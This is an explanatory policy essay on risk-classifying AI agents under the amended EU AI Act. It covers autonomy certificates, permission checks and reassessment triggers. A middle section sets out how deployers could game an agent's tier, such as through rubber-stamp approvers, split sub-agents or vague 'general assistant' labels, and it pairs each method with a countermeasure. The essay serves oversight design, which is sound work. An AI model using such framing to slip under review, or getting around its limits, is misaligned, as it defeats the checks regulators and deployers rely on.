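The provider decides whether its system is exempt, and must write down its reasons before putting the system on the market. A national authority can ask for those reasons and overrule the decision. The Commission wanted to drop the duty to register exempted systems in the EU database. Parliament and the Council kept it, though providers will have to submit less information, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a legal briefing. They were right to keep it, because an authority can hardly check an exemption it doesn't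 know about.

"Materially influence" will probably cause the same arguments that "inform" and "drive" caused for medical software. Suppose an agent reads 300 applications and writes a short summary of each for a recruiter. The provider could call this preparatory work. But if a summary leaves out a candidate's best qualification, the recruiter may reject the candidate without knowing about that qualification.

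Companies have more time to settle such questions than they expected. The EU published its amendment to the Act on 24 July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. The duties for the listed uses now start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. The duties for AI in regulated products follow in August 2028.

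### Agents with many uses

The same general office agent can book a room and compare job applicants. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classifies such systems by their intended purpose. The guidelines are not legally binding, but PLMJ, in *Classification of high risk AI systems*, expects supervisory authorities to take them into account.

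According to the law firm Freshfields, a provider can't avoid high-risk status under the draft merely by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service. If a system has several potential uses, the provider must describe them, and Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act* adds that the description must be consistent across all the provider's materials. A company that advertises an agent for "all your office work" but rules out hiring in the small print would probably fail this test.

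A deployer that repurposes a system for a listed use takes on the provider's duties under Article 25, as Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* notes. This fairly puts responsibility on the organisation that chose the use. But an employer whose staff start using an office agent to rank applicants may have no technical documentation for the agent and no way to produce any. The employer would do better to block this use until the builder can supply the documents.

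### How deployers could game a tier

Manufacturers of medical software influence its class mostly by how they describe it. A company that deploys an agent can also influence the agent's class by rearranging the people, permissions and software around it. The four methods below follow from the incentives and the device cases, and it is unclear how common any of them is.

If a company appoints an approver who never refuses, a person controls the agent's actions only nominally, like a doctor who signs each prescription that a program has in effect chosen. Feng and colleagues make a similar point about safety frameworks, arguing that an agent that can earn money by itself after a user gives a simple approval poses similar risks to one that needs no approval.

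The simplest countermeasure is to ignore the approver when setting the inherent tier. The Commission's draft does this for the high-risk class because, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains, human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose. Human review can still matter under Article 6(3), which includes it in the condition on patterns in earlier decisions.

If a company wants credit for its approver in the residual rating, it should plant harmless errors among the agent's proposals, as Hsu and colleagues suggest. An approver who catches 60% of errors would miss five in a row only about 1% of the time, so one who misses all five is almost certainly worse than that. It takes more planted errors to tell a very weak approver from one who never refuses, because an approver with the 13.6% catch rate in Anthropic's test would miss 20 in a row about 5% of the time.

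Another method is to split an agent's authority among several sub-agents. One collects applicants' documents, another scores them and a third drafts the rejections. The company describes each as a minor helper. The maker of the skin-check app in Hamburg similarly argued that its product only passed information on. Enzai, which sells AI governance software, says the draft guidelines treat an orchestrating agent and the sub-agents it coordinates towards a high-risk decision as one high-risk system.

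*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* gives a group of agents the highest risk tier of any member. This rule works when a harmless agent joins a dangerous one, but not when two medium-risk agents are dangerous only in combination. Classifying connected agents by their combined permissions covers both cases.

The "general assistant" label resembles the wellness claims and chatbot disclaimers in the device cases. The deployer declares no particular purpose for the agent, so the declaration contains no dangerous one. An assessor can check this by sampling the tasks that staff actually give the agent. If 2% of the requests in a personnel department involve comparing applicants, the department uses the agent for hiring, even if the agent is labeled a general assistant. Sampling intrudes on employees' privacy, so the assessor should look at categories of tasks instead of individual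 requests when the categories are enough.

The amended AI Act contains a stricter test that lawmakers could adapt. Its new ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent covers more than systems intended for that purpose. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that a provider also breaks the ban if the system's design or capabilities make such images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. Foreseeability alone would be far too broad a test for a general assistant, because people can foresee it doing almost any office task. The safeguards condition makes the test workable, because a provider could either block the ranking of applicants effectively or accept the tier that goes with that use.

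A company can also declare a narrow purpose while granting broad permissions. Suppose an agent for scheduling meetings can read, send and delete every message in a manager's mailbox. Its declared purpose understates what it can do. The assessor should compare the purpose with the permissions and, when assigning the tier, count any permission the agent doesn't need for that purpose. The company can then get a lower tier by removing the permission to delete messages, which also makes the agent safer.

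### What permissions can prove

The last countermeasure relies on permissions being harder to misstate than intended use, and there is good reason to think they are. An assessor can read an agent's credentials and list of tools from the system that enforces them, then try a forbidden action to see whether it fails. Two assessors should get the same answer this way, but they may disagree about what a stated use such as "supports the recruiter's decision" means.

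The service that receives an agent's requests can also check its permissions, and has no interest in the agent being placed in a low tier. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for organisations that will receive requests from other people's agents, describes three checks that the service makes on every consequential request. It verifies the digital signature of the agent's operator. It checks that the person's permission covers the exact action requested and is still valid. Then it applies its own limits, such as a spending cap or a fresh confirmation before something irreversible. If the request passes, the service issues a receipt that the person can use to challenge the action later. A receipt for a payment would also be evidence against a company's claim that its agent was read-only.

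These checks are much less informative when an agent works inside a person's ordinary browser session. Loosemore warns that the service may be unable to tell the agent from the customer. The agent has no permissions of its own to inspect, so the assessor has to assume it can do everything the person can do while logged in. Here, Loosemore relies on the service's own limits on the action.

An agent may have more access than its listed permissions show, because it inherited access from a shared account that nobody thought to list or gained it from another agent. A company could also deliberately narrow an agent's permissions just before an inspection and restore them the next day. An assessor should therefore check several months of permission changes and action logs, as well as the current settings.

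The more serious objection is that permissions don't reveal consequences. Deployments A and D can both have read-only access, but the permissions don't show that a wrong summary from A could kill a patient. Write access has the same problem. Permission to edit one field in a hospital database is trivial if the field holds a patient's preferred name but dangerous if it holds their allergies.

Permissions are good evidence of the most an agent can do directly, but not of how much that matters. The deployer therefore has to declare the users, the decisions that depend on the output, and the people an error could harm. An assessor can use the permissions to test part of that declaration. For an agent like A that affects people only through what they read, the assessor has to talk to the readers and watch how they use the output.

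### Autonomy certificates

An outside body would issue digital "autonomy certificates" for AI agents under a proposal by Feng and colleagues. Each certificate would state the highest of Feng and colleagues' five autonomy levels at which the agent can operate, and would apply to one combination of model, prompts, tools and operating environment. Other developers and agents could read it before working with the agent.

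To get a certificate, the developer would give the outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The body, which could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company, would run private tests and either issue the certificate or ask for changes. Feng and colleagues compare these certificates to the ones websites use for encryption and authentication. An agent with a valid autonomy certificate can still be dangerous, just as a fraudulent shop can have a valid website certificate.

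They think reading the agent's code is a useful first check but doesn't show how the agent interacts with its user, so they suggest an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks without a user. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it gets the highest level of autonomy. If it doesn't, a person or another AI system helps a little more in each round, starting with approvals and rejections, until the agent succeeds. The amount of help it needed determines its level.

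Feng and colleagues' procedure seems to measure the wrong thing for a safety certificate. It measures how much help an agent needs, although they themselves argue that autonomy is separate from capability. Suppose an agent sends payments without asking anyone and gets 30% of them wrong. It fails the first round, then succeeds once a tester rejects the bad payments, so it gets a lower autonomy level than a more accurate agent with the same freedom. In real use, it would still send payments without asking. A better test would record whether the agent waits when nobody answers its request for approval.

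The certificate would also record only how autonomous an agent is, not what it does. Businesses have asked UK regulators to consider both, according to the law firm Wiggin. The certificate would go to the developer, although the deployer chooses much of the operating environment. A bank deploying the agent could still treat the certificate as an upper limit on autonomy. If the certificate requires an approver, the bank shouldn't be able to run the agent without one until somebody has tested that arrangement.

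### When to classify an agent again

A tier describes the agent as it was on the day of the assessment. *ARC* tells users to reassess after any change in capabilities, tools or deployment context. Five kinds of change should trigger a new look:

| Change | Example | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | D, which answers policy questions, gets an email account | Whether it can now send confidential information outside |
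| Wider permissions | B's limit per transfer rises from $1,000 to $50,000 | The largest loss from one error, and the check before payment |
| Less review | A doctor sees 10% of C's prescription renewals instead of all of them | Who can still stop a wrong renewal |
| New users | A's summaries go to patients as well as clinicians | Whether the readers can spot an error |
| New model | The builder replaces the model behind any of the four | How the agent behaves, and whether it can get around its limits |

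Software can detect most of these changes. A company could store the approved model version, tools, permissions and review settings, and have its platform suspend the agent when the current settings no longer match. New users are harder to catch because the platform can't detect that a clinician has started forwarding summaries to patients. The company also needs its supplier to promise to announce model updates, since a supplier can change a hosted model without changing the customer's settings.

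Users may change the level of review. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* points out that the developer, the deployer or the end user may decide how much an agent does without approval. If employees can switch on automatic approval, the deployer should either disable that option or assume they will use it when setting the tier.

A full reassessment after every small update would be expensive, and companies might delay security fixes to avoid it. Feng and colleagues would allow faster renewal of their certificates after minor changes. A company should also be able to reduce an agent's authority at once, for example by removing a tool or lowering a payment limit, but should wait for an assessment before expanding it.

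European law gives some providers a reason to avoid changing their systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a provider that lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the new duties apply can keep selling the same type and model without additional obligations, as long as the design stays the same. Similar transitional rules helped one of the two skin-check apps in Germany. A provider covered by this exemption might keep an outdated AI model, or argue that replacing it doesn't change the design. That argument should fail if the new AI model behaves differently enough to need new tests.

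No list of changes will catch the drift that Engin and Hand describe, in which clinicians gradually stop overriding an advisory tool. The company has to watch what people do, and plant errors again if reviewers start rejecting fewer proposals. A tier should also expire after a fixed period, perhaps a year for an agent like A, so that somebody has to return to the ward and check whether clinicians still open the records behind the summaries.
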